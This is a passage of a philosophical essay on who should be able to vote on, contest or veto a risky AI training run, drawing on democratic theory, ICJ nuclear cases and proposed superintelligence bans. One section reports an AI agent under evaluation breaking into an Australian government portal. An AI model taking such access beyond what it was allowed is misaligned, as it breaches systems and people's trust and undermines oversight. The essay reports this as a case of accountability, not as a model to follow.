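The company could not override a binding vote. But someone would first have to decide who may vote, and people can't settle that by voting, because the earlier vote would need its own list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The all-affected principle would give a vote to everyone whose interests are at stake, but it is hard to list those people.

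### From the affected to everyone

The best-known attempt is Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, from 2007. A reader's published notes on the article (2021) give its main steps, which run roughly like this:

1. Whom a decision actually affects depends on what the decision turns out to be.
2. What it turns out to be depends on who makes it.
3. So nobody can list the people actually affected until the decision has been made, when it is too late to invite them.
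4. The electorate should therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, compared with how things stand now.
5. The possible outcomes depend on the agenda, and somebody has to set that too.
6. Almost anything could go on an agenda, so almost everyone is possibly affected and should have a vote.

Suppose a vote is owed only to people the decision actually affects, and only the company's directors vote on the training run. If they cancel it, the woman is no worse off than she is now, so they were right to leave her out. If they approve it, she faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so they were wrong. The directors can't use this rule to decide who votes, because they would need to know the result first. Counting possible effects solves this, because approval would endanger her and the directors know that before the vote.

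So is everyone else alive. The training run therefore has a worldwide electorate at step 4, and the argument doesn't need the last two steps, which are the hardest to believe.

Even when everyone has an equal vote, the order in which options are put to a vote can decide the outcome. For example, the world's voters might fall into three equal groups. The first ranks starting the run now first, a delay second and a ban third. The second prefers a delay, then a ban, then starting now. The third prefers a ban, but would rather start now than delay because it thinks a delay would let less careful companies catch up. If officials put two of the options to a vote and then match the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so they could get any of the three outcomes by choosing which option to hold back.

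Goodin accepts "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere" as an ideal, but thinks it impossible. He also wants to keep people's private lives and the internal affairs of businesses out of the electorate's reach. His fallback is international law, under which people outside the electorate could be compensated for a decision's effects on them.

That would work well enough for one of his examples, a government's fishing quota that binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreign boats, because money can make up for a lost catch. It would not work for a run that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

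*Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), proposes a more modest extension of the vote. Living near people used to be a good sign that one would deal with them often, deeply, on many matters and with near certainty. The chapter argues that foreigners who now interact with a country in that way should be able to vote there, or at least on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. The woman's dealings with the company are neither frequent nor certain, but the chapter allows that a single unlikely encounter can matter more than years of routine ones, as a meeting with an oncologist might.

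### Due consideration, consultation and inclusion

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, would give most of the people affected by a decision less than consultation. He thinks they can generally demand only that the deciders give their interests due consideration, an idea he takes from Ludvig Beckman. Sometimes they should also be able to put their case directly to the deciders. They have a right to join the deciding body only in a still narrower range of cases.

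Miller quotes Claudio López-Guerra, who says a right to just treatment by a group is "quite different from being entitled to participate" in its decisions. Miller also cites Ben Saunders and David Owen to support the claim that there are usually other ways to make sure a decider takes people's interests into account.

Like Valentini, Miller uses the example of a job candidate, who has no seat on the appointment committee. He adds the employees of firms bidding for a government contract, who may have a lot of money at stake but should still have no part in awarding it. He argues that their votes would bias a decision that ought to be impartial. That doesn't explain why Nozick's rejected suitor has no vote, since nobody has to be impartial about whom to marry. The suitor has no vote because the decision belongs to the person he wants to marry.

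Neither explanation helps the company much. The woman's life does not belong to the company the way a person's choice of husband belongs to her. If the worry is bias, it is the company that resembles a bidder, because it stands to profit from the answer, and yet it currently makes the decision alone.

Still, a risk of death doesn't by itself turn a claim to fair treatment into a claim to a vote. Patients waiting for a liver may die without one, but few people would let them vote on who gets the next one. A man on trial for his life doesn't sit on the jury. The more these people have at stake, the more they need somebody impartial to decide. Instead of a vote, the patients get published criteria that apply to all of them, and the defendant gets a lawyer and an appeal. These protections can be worth a lot, and someone who agrees with Miller could say that the woman is owed protections of this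 kind rather than a vote.

Miller's cases seem to apply to estimating the risk, but not to deciding how much risk to accept. A jury has to find out whether the defendant committed the crime, and a transplant team applies criteria that somebody has already chosen. Specialists could similarly estimate how likely the run is to kill everyone, and an electorate of 8 billion would probably do this badly. But no specialist knows whether an extra month of life for everyone is worth a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. An impartial body would have no standard to apply until people had chosen one, and voting is a familiar way to choose.

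Miller also distinguishes a democracy's domain (where and to whom its decisions apply), its constituency (who takes part) and its scope (what it may decide). When these don't match, changing any one of them can help. For example, some countries now apply their criminal laws to people anywhere in the world. Goodin concludes that the all-subjected principle would give those foreigners votes too. Miller would rather shrink the domain by having states stop making such laws, except where self-defence requires them.

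A few directors decide whether to start the training run, but it affects the whole world. Nobody can confine the danger to fewer people, because it crosses borders. The remaining remedies are to include everyone in the decision or to prohibit companies from starting such runs, though a prohibition would not give those affected a say.

### Voice for the affected, votes for the subjected

Gillerke (2022), in *Voice and Vote*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bayreuth, treats the all-affected and all-subjected principles as complementary. People whom an institution affects should have a voice in what it does, and people subject to its rule should have a vote. This position rests on an account of legitimacy as a balance between power and reason, in which democratic institutions demand obedience but ideally also grow out of inclusive deliberation. On this view, the woman would get a voice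 in the training run, and the company's fellow citizens would get votes. A veto would presumably go with the vote, since both are powers over the decision.

One practical attraction of the division is that it would give foreigners something without giving them a vote in every country whose policies affect them. Dahl raised the possibility of such votes half-jokingly, but it troubled him.

But it looks arbitrary in this case. The company's government orders its citizens to pay taxes and obey speed limits, but it doesn't order them to bear the risk of extinction, which reaches them exactly as it reaches the woman. One could reply that citizens get a vote because they live under a whole body of law. That is a good reason to give citizens a vote, but a weaker reason to deny one to everybody else. Nobody can refuse a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, whereas a citizen can at least break a law and take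 the punishment.

### Weighting votes by what people have at stake

Dahl also worried that people with more at stake would seem to deserve more say, and some philosophers think they do. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, argue that a person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects her relative to others. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who votes yes, and slightly to the other two, who vote no. The table gives each yes vote a weight of 5 and each no vote a weight of 2.

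| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cal | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes (5) | No (2) | No (2) | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 4 |
| Y | No (2) | Yes (5) | No (2) | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 4 |
| Z | No (2) | No (2) | Yes (5) | Fails, 1 to 2 | Passes, 5 to 4 |

With weighted votes, each person wins the decision that matters most to them and loses two that hardly matter to them, while equal votes produce the opposite result. Angell and Huseby think weighted votes therefore leave people with more control over their own lives.

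Weighting votes by stakes seems to violate the rule of one person, one vote. Angell and Huseby answer with an argument from Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who wrote in 2010 that the usual case for equal votes assumes roughly equal stakes. When stakes are plainly unequal, they think, equal power is disrespectful to people who must submit to "the will of the unconcerned or the less concerned". Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's further proposal to adjust the weights according to how well off people are from the standpoint of social justice. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, proportional influence fits best with a view of democracy as a way of adding up interests.

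Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggested in 2014 that everyone should instead have the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they liked. A sensible voter might use all of hers on a vote about extinction. If everyone did that, their votes would be equal again, and they would have no voting power left for decisions about schools or pensions.

Angell and Huseby's weights would make little difference to a vote on the training run either, because everyone stands to lose their life. If a life counts as 100 and the benefits of success add between 0 and 10 to a person's stake, the weights range from 100 to 110. Even if every supporter had a weight of 110 and every opponent had 100, the supporters would need about 48% of voters to win instead of 50%, so the weights could change the result only if the vote was already close.

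Weights could do more if they depended on something other than the loss of a life, but the results are strange. Counting years of life at risk gives a 20-year-old with 60 years left nearly seven times the weight of an 80-year-old with nine. But suppose the same two people vote on whether to wait ten years for safer AI, with the odds used earlier. Waiting lowers the 80-year-old's chance at a long life by 50 percentage points, while not waiting lowers the 20-year-old's by eight, so the older voter gets about six times the weight of the younger one. Officials could therefore change who dominated the electorate by rewording the ballot paper.

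Expected gain is an even worse measure. Angell and Huseby deny that weighting would generally let the rich dominate, because a large sum of money is not always a strong interest. A few poor people about to lose a place important to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment. But the executive who values success as much as five extra years of life can expect to gain over 100 times as much from the run as the woman can, so weighting by expected gain would give his vote over 100 times the weight of hers.

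### The outvoted

Suppose that 70% of people would receive the new medicines and 30% live in countries that can't afford them. Everyone has about 40 years left to live. On average, the run lengthens each life in the larger group by about 16 days and shortens each life in the smaller group by about 15. If people vote according to their own prospects, the run wins by 70 to 30. Weighting the votes by those expected gains and losses changes the result to about 71 to 29.

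The people in the smaller group face the same danger as before the vote, and they may now find it harder to complain. They can no longer say that the company gambled with their lives without asking, because the company can reply that they had the same share in the decision as everyone else and lost. Miller points out that including a group might not change the result, and that a majority facing new opponents could even harden its position. He also says that a vote never gives complete protection against domination.

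Defenders of voting can fairly reply that any rule leaves someone exposed to some harm. If the 30% could always stop the run, the other 70% would lose medicines that most of them wanted, and some of them would die sooner. A majority that shares the danger also has some reason to be careful, although it may care too little that others face the same risk without any benefit. Requiring a larger majority would help some minorities, but not the smallest ones.

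Angell and Huseby don't rely on votes alone here. They think people's equal moral worth "bans the sacrifice of the vital interests of some" for the benefit of others, except in extreme cases. If so, no majority may do whatever it likes with the woman's life. This protects her, but through a limit on what voters may decide, which someone other than the voters would have to enforce.

### Who can vote on superintelligence now

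No worldwide electorate exists, so the nearest thing to a vote on runs like this one is a vote in a national legislature. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in the United States Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bills would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company could therefore tell before it began training whether the law applied.

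The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the proposal little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But neither the Senate bill nor the House bill had become law after the election. The Senate had referred its bill to the commerce committee, and the House had sent its version to the oversight committee. If the bills don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail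 AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and many of them could not vote in November's congressional elections. Children could not, although they have the most years to lose, and neither could foreign engineers at American AI companies. Puerto Rico's 3 million people have no voting member of Congress. Those who could vote were choosing candidates whose platforms covered much more than AI. Some places voted directly on AI data centres, and most voters opposed them, but Tom's Hardware attributes this largely to electricity bills, noise and other local effects. One person who replied to Ansari's post said he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. A ban could leave him on the losing side, like the 80-year-old.

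In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, that would prohibit superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can get round or disable the human authorities. This definition has a difficulty like the one Goodin found with the actually affected, because nobody may know what a system can do until someone has trained it. The bill tries to address this by also restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into building a superintelligence.

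Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found ministers open to narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, aims to prevent development within the United Kingdom, so even if it passed, a British voter's share in that decision would not stop development in California.

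The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7 to 0 for its own ban on superintelligence. The mayor announced a veto, partly because enforcing the ban might mean monitoring people's private digital activity, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, admitted that it was unenforceable but hoped other cities would act.

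The woman has no vote in any of these places. Both national bills call for international agreements, but governments would negotiate them. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* for a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. If she lives in a weak country, the coalition might save her life without consulting her government. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said on 30 November that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but her government may be unelected and have no part in the G20 talks.

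*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that cases like hers seem wrong because of inequality rather than exclusion. Voters in the United States can elect a Congress with the power to stop a run that endangers her, while she has no comparable power to protect them. If inequality is the real complaint, giving her a vote in American elections is one possible remedy, and giving her own government more power over the companies is another.

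## The right to contest a decision

A person who has no vote on a decision may still be able to require someone other than the decision-maker to review it. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers the best-known argument for giving people this power. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are free only if they do not live at anyone else's mercy.

### Power that nobody checks

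The standard example of domination is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Republicans think he is unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody could stop him. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, he would be free for as long as the master stayed kind. As Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) explain in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Pettit thinks people are dominated when somebody else can interfere with their choices at will and with impunity, without having to justify it to anyone. Domination comes in degrees, so better safeguards can reduce it without removing it.

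Maheshwari and Nyholm extend the idea to risk with a case from Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". Companies had moved their trials to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules in states such as California, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. The boy was unhurt, but Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the trials still wronged the residents, because the company decided how safe their streets would be and the residents had no control over it.

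The company planning the training run has the same kind of power over the woman. Cutting the risk to 1 in a million would make her much safer, but she would still depend on the company's goodwill. The company has this power even though its executives would die too. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that two drunk drivers can dominate each other, because each takes the other's life into his hands.

This account may condemn too much, since someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this counts against the frisbee player, but that the benefits of such activities often outweigh it. That reply concedes a lot, because the company would also say that the benefits of its medicines outweigh the risk. A better reply seems to be that most everyday risks come with checks. A driver needs a licence, the police can stop him,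 and anyone he injures can sue, whereas no court would be left to hear a case if the training run killed everyone.

The account also fits adults better than children, because Pettit's theory concerns how adults treat one another. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that endangering a baby may be wrong for some other reason. A baby can't contest a decision, so an adult would have to do it on the baby's behalf.

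Whether the father in Chandler complains or the company consults him, the company judges his objection to the car trials. If he has a right to contest, a court or a safety agency judges it instead and can halt the trials if he is right. He still needs a good reason, whereas a veto would let him keep the cars off his street for any reason.

Pettit doesn't think the ability to challenge decisions is enough by itself. He holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026). For most republicans, that control would include votes.

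### What a working right needs

For the woman to contest the training run effectively, she needs at least five things:

- Standing: some body must be willing to hear her, even though she is a foreigner and nothing has happened to her yet.
- Information: she must learn about the run before it starts, and know enough to say what is wrong with it.
- An impartial forum: the people who judge her case must not work for the company or stand to profit from the run.
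- A remedy: they must be able to change or cancel the decision, and somebody must be able to enforce their ruling.
- Suspension: the run must wait until they have decided.

Suspension often matters little when a court can repair the harm. If an office wrongly stops a man's pension, a court can restore it a year later with the arrears. Suppose that someone with a good case has a chance *w* of winning, and that there is a chance *s* that the activity stops while the court considers it. If it doesn't stop, the harm happens before the ruling, and a court that rules for her can undo only a share *r* of it. On average, the right then prevents or repairs this share of the harm:

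*w* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*]

Suppose *w* is 80% and a court can undo 95% of the harm from losing a pension. The right then protects the pensioner against 76% of that harm without suspension and 80% with suspension. Nobody can undo extinction, so in that case *r* is zero and the formula reduces to *w* × *s*. Without suspension, the right then gives no protection, however good the judges are. Suspension also postpones the danger when the challenger eventually loses, which none of the other four conditions does.

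Waiting also does harm. At Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people would die of ordinary causes during a six-month review. If the new medicines would have given each of them another year, the delay would take away about a day and a half of life per person alive today. Halving the run's 1 in 1,000 risk would add about a week per person, so the review would be worthwhile if it had at least a one in five chance of doing that. But if the medicines would extend life to 1,400 years, the delay would take away more than five years per person, while halving the risk would add only about eight months. A court therefore needs some test for when to suspend an activity.

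### Nuclear weapons before the Court

The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) is an interim order, which applies only until the Court decides the case. The Court hears disputes between governments and makes such orders to prevent irreparable harm to the rights in dispute. France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966, and Australia complained that fallout was landing on its territory without its consent. The Court granted Australia the order by 8 votes to 6, and on the same day granted New Zealand one by the same vote in a parallel case.

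The table sets Australia's case beside one that the Marshall Islands brought four decades later.

| Ruling | What the applicant wanted | What the Court decided | What happened to the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia v France, interim order, June 1973 | A halt to all French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific until judgment | By 8 votes to 6, France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory | France held two more series of tests, in July and August 1973 and from June to September 1974 |
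| Australia v France, judgment, December 1974 | A ruling that further atmospheric tests were unlawful, and an order to end them | By 9 votes to 6, nothing remained to decide, because France had undertaken to stop | France finished its 1974 series and promised no more atmospheric tests in the region |
| Marshall Islands v United Kingdom, October 2016 | A ruling that Britain had failed to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, and an order to comply within a year | On the President's casting vote after an 8–8 split, the case could not proceed | Britain kept its nuclear weapons |

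Australia had standing to ask an impartial court for an interim order, and it got one in only six weeks. But France would not tell it when the next tests would take place or how large the explosions would be. France also stayed away from the hearings and denied that the Court had jurisdiction, partly because it had made an exception for "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". A government that wanted a dangerous training run to go ahead might well claim a similar exception.

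Enforcement was the main weakness. The International Court of Justice has no police force, and it sent its order to the United Nations Security Council, where France had a veto. The Court's judgment came 19 months after Australia applied, and it recorded that Australia called the tests that followed the order a "clear and deliberate breach". On paper, Australia had all five conditions except full information, but the suspension it won did not stop the tests.

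In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice treated French public statements as a binding promise to end the atmospheric tests. Australia therefore got much of what it wanted, but no ruling on whether the tests had been lawful. The case may have led France to stop sooner, but protests or progress in weapons design may have mattered more. In May 1973 a French minister told parliament that the government did not plan to cancel or modify its programme, and France completed two more series of tests before it stopped.

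Fiji asked to join Australia's case as well. The Court put off Fiji's request until it had decided whether it could hear the dispute, and it never decided that question.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sued nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014. Its complaint was about disarmament, not compensation for those tests. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the other six declined to accept it for this case.

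In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously declared that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands later sued Britain over this obligation, but the case failed on the narrower ground that no legal dispute existed when it began (*Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, 2016). Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". The judges held that this did not make Britain, which had not attended, aware of an accusation against it, and that the lawsuit itself could not create a dispute. A clear letter to London beforehand might have been enough to establish one.

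Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, calls the ruling a "fiasco", connects it with the 1974 rulings, and accuses the Court of bowing to nuclear-armed states. Britain had also objected that the other nuclear powers were absent from the case and that a judgment would have no practical effect. An AI company could raise both objections, since stopping one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on.

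The woman would be in a weaker position than Australia or the Marshall Islands, because only governments can bring these cases. She would have to persuade her own government to sue the company's government, which might not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

### Answers from OpenAI

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said that it had seen no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the agent got in, when it emailed a publicly available address.

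On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. He apologised, and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, and had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

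This was a lot to learn from a foreign company, but much of it depended on the company's cooperation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon. The committee also had to rely largely on companies' own reviews to find out whether there had been other breaches. Kwon said OpenAI had found none in Australia beyond those already public, and Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any of its own.

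A parliamentary committee can publish findings and recommend laws, but it cannot fine OpenAI, award damages or order the company to stop training a model. The Australian government had more options. At the time of the hearing, it was considering whether the breach was illegal and whether to make companies report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome. It could also restrict a company's access to the Australian market, although this gives it less leverage than the European Union, whose market is larger.

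Rost cites Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. The hearing made OpenAI answer questions in public and revealed some of what had happened, but the only sanction was embarrassment. It took place 110 days after the breach, a delay that was bearable because the agent had only read some statistics. Such inquiries can still help with a greater danger if they are held before it occurs. Requiring companies to report small failures promptly would give people like the woman better evidence for challenging the next training run.

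### Judges and technical risk

Because judges and politicians are not engineers, they might stop a safe run after hearing a frightening witness, or allow a dangerous one because they misunderstood the evidence. A court can act without settling a scientific dispute, as the International Court of Justice did in its Nuclear Tests order. France pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health. The court found only that the information before it, including United Nations reports on radiation, did not rule out irreparable damage.

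Judges can decide whether a disaster is possible, but if opponents had to show only that, hardly any new technology could go ahead. A fairer test would require the woman to identify a specific and credible flaw in the company's safety evidence. She could do this only if the company had to disclose that evidence to her or to specialists acting for her, so a stricter test for suspension makes access to information more important.

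Expertise also doesn't entitle anyone to be in charge. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". The company's engineers may know far more about the run than any judge, which makes them valuable witnesses.

Rost argues that people can contest power only if they can tell when someone is using it arbitrarily, which they might be unable to do if a superintelligent AI governed them. Rost thinks better institutions would not solve this problem, so it needs new political theory. The training run would raise a similar problem if the company's safety evidence came from an AI whose reasoning no human could check. Judges, regulators and outside evaluators might then fail together, since they depend on people being able to understand the system. A court could keep the run suspended until someone could check the evidence, which would amount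 to a ban if nobody ever could.

The democratic objection is that unelected judges should not overrule the people's representatives. It is weak when the judges are reviewing a company, since the public did not elect its directors either. It is stronger if Congress has voted to allow the run, although the woman had no vote for Congress, and a court may be the only body in the company's country that has to listen to her. The court could reduce the conflict by sending a faulty decision back with reasons instead of replacing it. Congress might then correct the fault and allow the run again, in which case the woman would be no safer despite winning her case.

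## The veto: individual, community and state consent

With a veto, the woman could stop the training run without proving that anyone had made a mistake, and Congress could not simply allow it again. The argument for giving her one is that nobody may put another person's life at risk without that person's consent. The run puts her life at risk, so the company needs her consent, and it needs everyone else's for the same reason.

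A game of Russian roulette makes the first premise hard to deny. In *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) describe a player who loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires. He doesn't seem to wrong anybody if he aims at his own head, but if he aims at an unsuspecting stranger, he seems to wrong her even when the chamber is empty. They then ask whether he would do less wrong if the gun had 1,000 chambers, which would match the odds of the training run. Most people would probably say yes, but few would say that he may pull the trigger, even if he plans to give the stranger a prize if she survives.

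### Everyday risks and Hansson's conditions

But the same premise would forbid nearly everything else. The philosopher Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, the result would be "a society of stalemates". Any resident could stop other people from driving in her town, and they could stop her from heating her house with coal because the smoke slightly endangers their health.

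One way to limit the veto is to require consent only above some level of risk. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that believers in strict rights could not accept such a threshold, because they hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights and so have no principled reason to ignore small probabilities. People set thresholds anyway. Hansson reports that the usual proposals for a risk of death too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are difficult to find. The run's risk is 1 in 1,000, so a threshold in this range would not exempt the company from needing consent.

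Hansson's own answer, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), is that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. A fair system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person can override it. He later turned this into two conditions, which Rogers and colleagues quote from his 2013 book:

- The risk comes from a "persistently justice-seeking" social practice that benefits the exposed person, and she shows that she accepts the practice by using what it offers.
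- She has as much influence over her exposure as every similarly exposed person can have without losing the benefits that justify the risk.

Driving passes fairly easily. Most people gain from roads, and drivers endanger one another as well as pedestrians.

Whether the training run belongs to a social practice depends on how broadly we describe it. Rogers and colleagues found the conditions hard to apply to breast screening, a commercial genome test and a guideline that widened the diagnosis of high blood pressure, partly because health care has no clear boundaries. AI has the same problem. If the practice is technology in general, the woman has benefited from it all her life. If it is training models that might kill everyone, only a few companies take part, and nobody imposes a similar risk on them in return. The narrower description seems fairer, because companies could give up such runs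 without giving up technology, or even AI.

On the stipulated figures, the run is to the woman's advantage, since she can expect to gain a month of life and lose two weeks. But Hansson distrusts averages for this kind of danger. They are a good guide to road safety, because luck evens out over thousands of accidents, but not to a nuclear war or an ecological disaster that threatens human life, because there would be no other cases to offset it. And the run has no advantage for people who could never afford the medicines.

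Hansson requires a practice to be "justice-seeking" in order to exclude arrangements like dangerous, badly paid jobs, which leave workers better off than unemployment would but give most of the benefit to employers who face none of the danger. AI executives would share the danger, but the executive in the earlier example expects to gain over 100 times as much as the woman. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business complains that a few companies, and very few people inside them, control frontier AI, often without the knowledge or consent of those it affects. Still, a practice can be justice-seeking before it achieves justice. A binding promise to sell the medicines at prices poor countries can afford would be a serious start.

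Acceptance is harder to arrange. The woman has never used the company's products, and she can't use medicines that don't exist yet. If she takes them after the run, she accepts the benefit when the danger is over. Even if her employer required her to use a chatbot every day, that would be poor evidence that she accepted a risk of extinction.

However, this requirement may be too strong. Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, doesn't fly, so he hasn't accepted the practice by using it. A strict reading would let him ground every aircraft, which would bring back the individual veto. Hansson could reply that Jeb uses some form of transport, but that reply works only if we describe the practice broadly, and a broad description would also help the company.

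According to Rogers and colleagues, the second condition rules out an individual veto, under which each person dictates the terms of her own exposure and so makes the practice impossible. It also rules out a benevolent dictatorship. The training run fails this condition because the company's directors have all the formal influence and the woman has none. The condition can't mean that she is entitled only to influence that never stops anything, though the company might argue this on the grounds that any influence strong enough to stop the run would lose the medicines. A worldwide vote might approve some runs and reject others, which would not make them all impossible.

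Under Hansson's conditions, the company may not start the run for now, but the woman has no veto. Her refusal alone would no longer count against the run if the company shared the benefits fairly, people accepted the practice and she had an equal influence over it.

### Unanimous consent

The case against an individual veto is partly arithmetic. If *n* parties each refuse with probability *r*, independently of one another, the chance that they all agree is

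(1 − *r*)^*n*

| Who must agree | Chance that each one refuses | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 193 states | 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 193 states | 1 in 1,000 | 82% |
| 8 billion people | 1 in 1 billion | 0.03% |
| 8 billion people | 1 in 100 billion | 92% |

For universal consent to have a 50% chance, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion, and no proposal is that popular. Even if all 8 billion people wanted the run, there would be 8,000 refusals if one person in a million refused by mistake.

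Independence is again a doubtful assumption, but here it may understate the chance of agreement, because governments copy their allies. If the 193 states followed ten leading governments, each 99% likely to agree, all would agree about 90% of the time. A rule requiring every state to agree is therefore demanding but not hopeless, unlike a rule requiring every person to agree, which amounts to a ban.

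Some people who don't mind the danger may still refuse consent in order to be paid for it. Suppose the medicines are worth $1,000 to each person, or $8 trillion altogether, and one person in 100 demands $1 million to consent. The company would owe $80 trillion, ten times what the medicines are worth, so the run would not go ahead even if nobody thought it too dangerous. A law against selling consent would remove this motive for refusing, but it would also prevent people from bargaining for a fairer deal. For example, a poor country might withhold its consent until its citizens can afford the medicines. They arguably deserve this, and the veto may be the only bargaining power the country has.

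### What a refusal costs other people

A person who refuses also affects everyone who wanted the run. On the stipulated figures, the run would add about 670 million expected years of life to the world's population and take away about 320 million, so one refusal would forgo a net gain of roughly 350 million. A contractualist would not add up these years. But if the medicines would give one dying man ten more years, his complaint against her refusal looks much bigger than hers against the run, which shortens her expected life by two weeks.

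She can reply that his illness, not her refusal, would kill him. A man who needs a kidney has no right to hers, even if he will die without it and she would be fine with one. The comparison isn't exact, since her refusal would also stop other people who are willing to take the risk for his sake. But they can't take this risk without imposing it on her, so her refusal is more defensible than, say, refusing to let him try a risky drug on himself.

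Her reply still doesn't justify a veto over every risk, because a veto takes no account of the size of the risk. The same reply would apply just as well if the run had a 1 in 1 trillion chance of killing her, and at those odds her refusal would look unreasonable.

A consent requirement also fails to settle what to do when every option endangers somebody. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Sending in the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to sacrifice the repairman. If everyone involved had a veto, the repairman would probably block the first plan and a neighbour the second, and nobody would deal with the leak.

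Cancelling a training run is usually safer than ignoring a gas leak. But if cancelling it would let a more reckless company go first, the woman is at risk either way, and a rule against endangering her without her consent doesn't determine which risk she should face.

### Free, prior and informed consent

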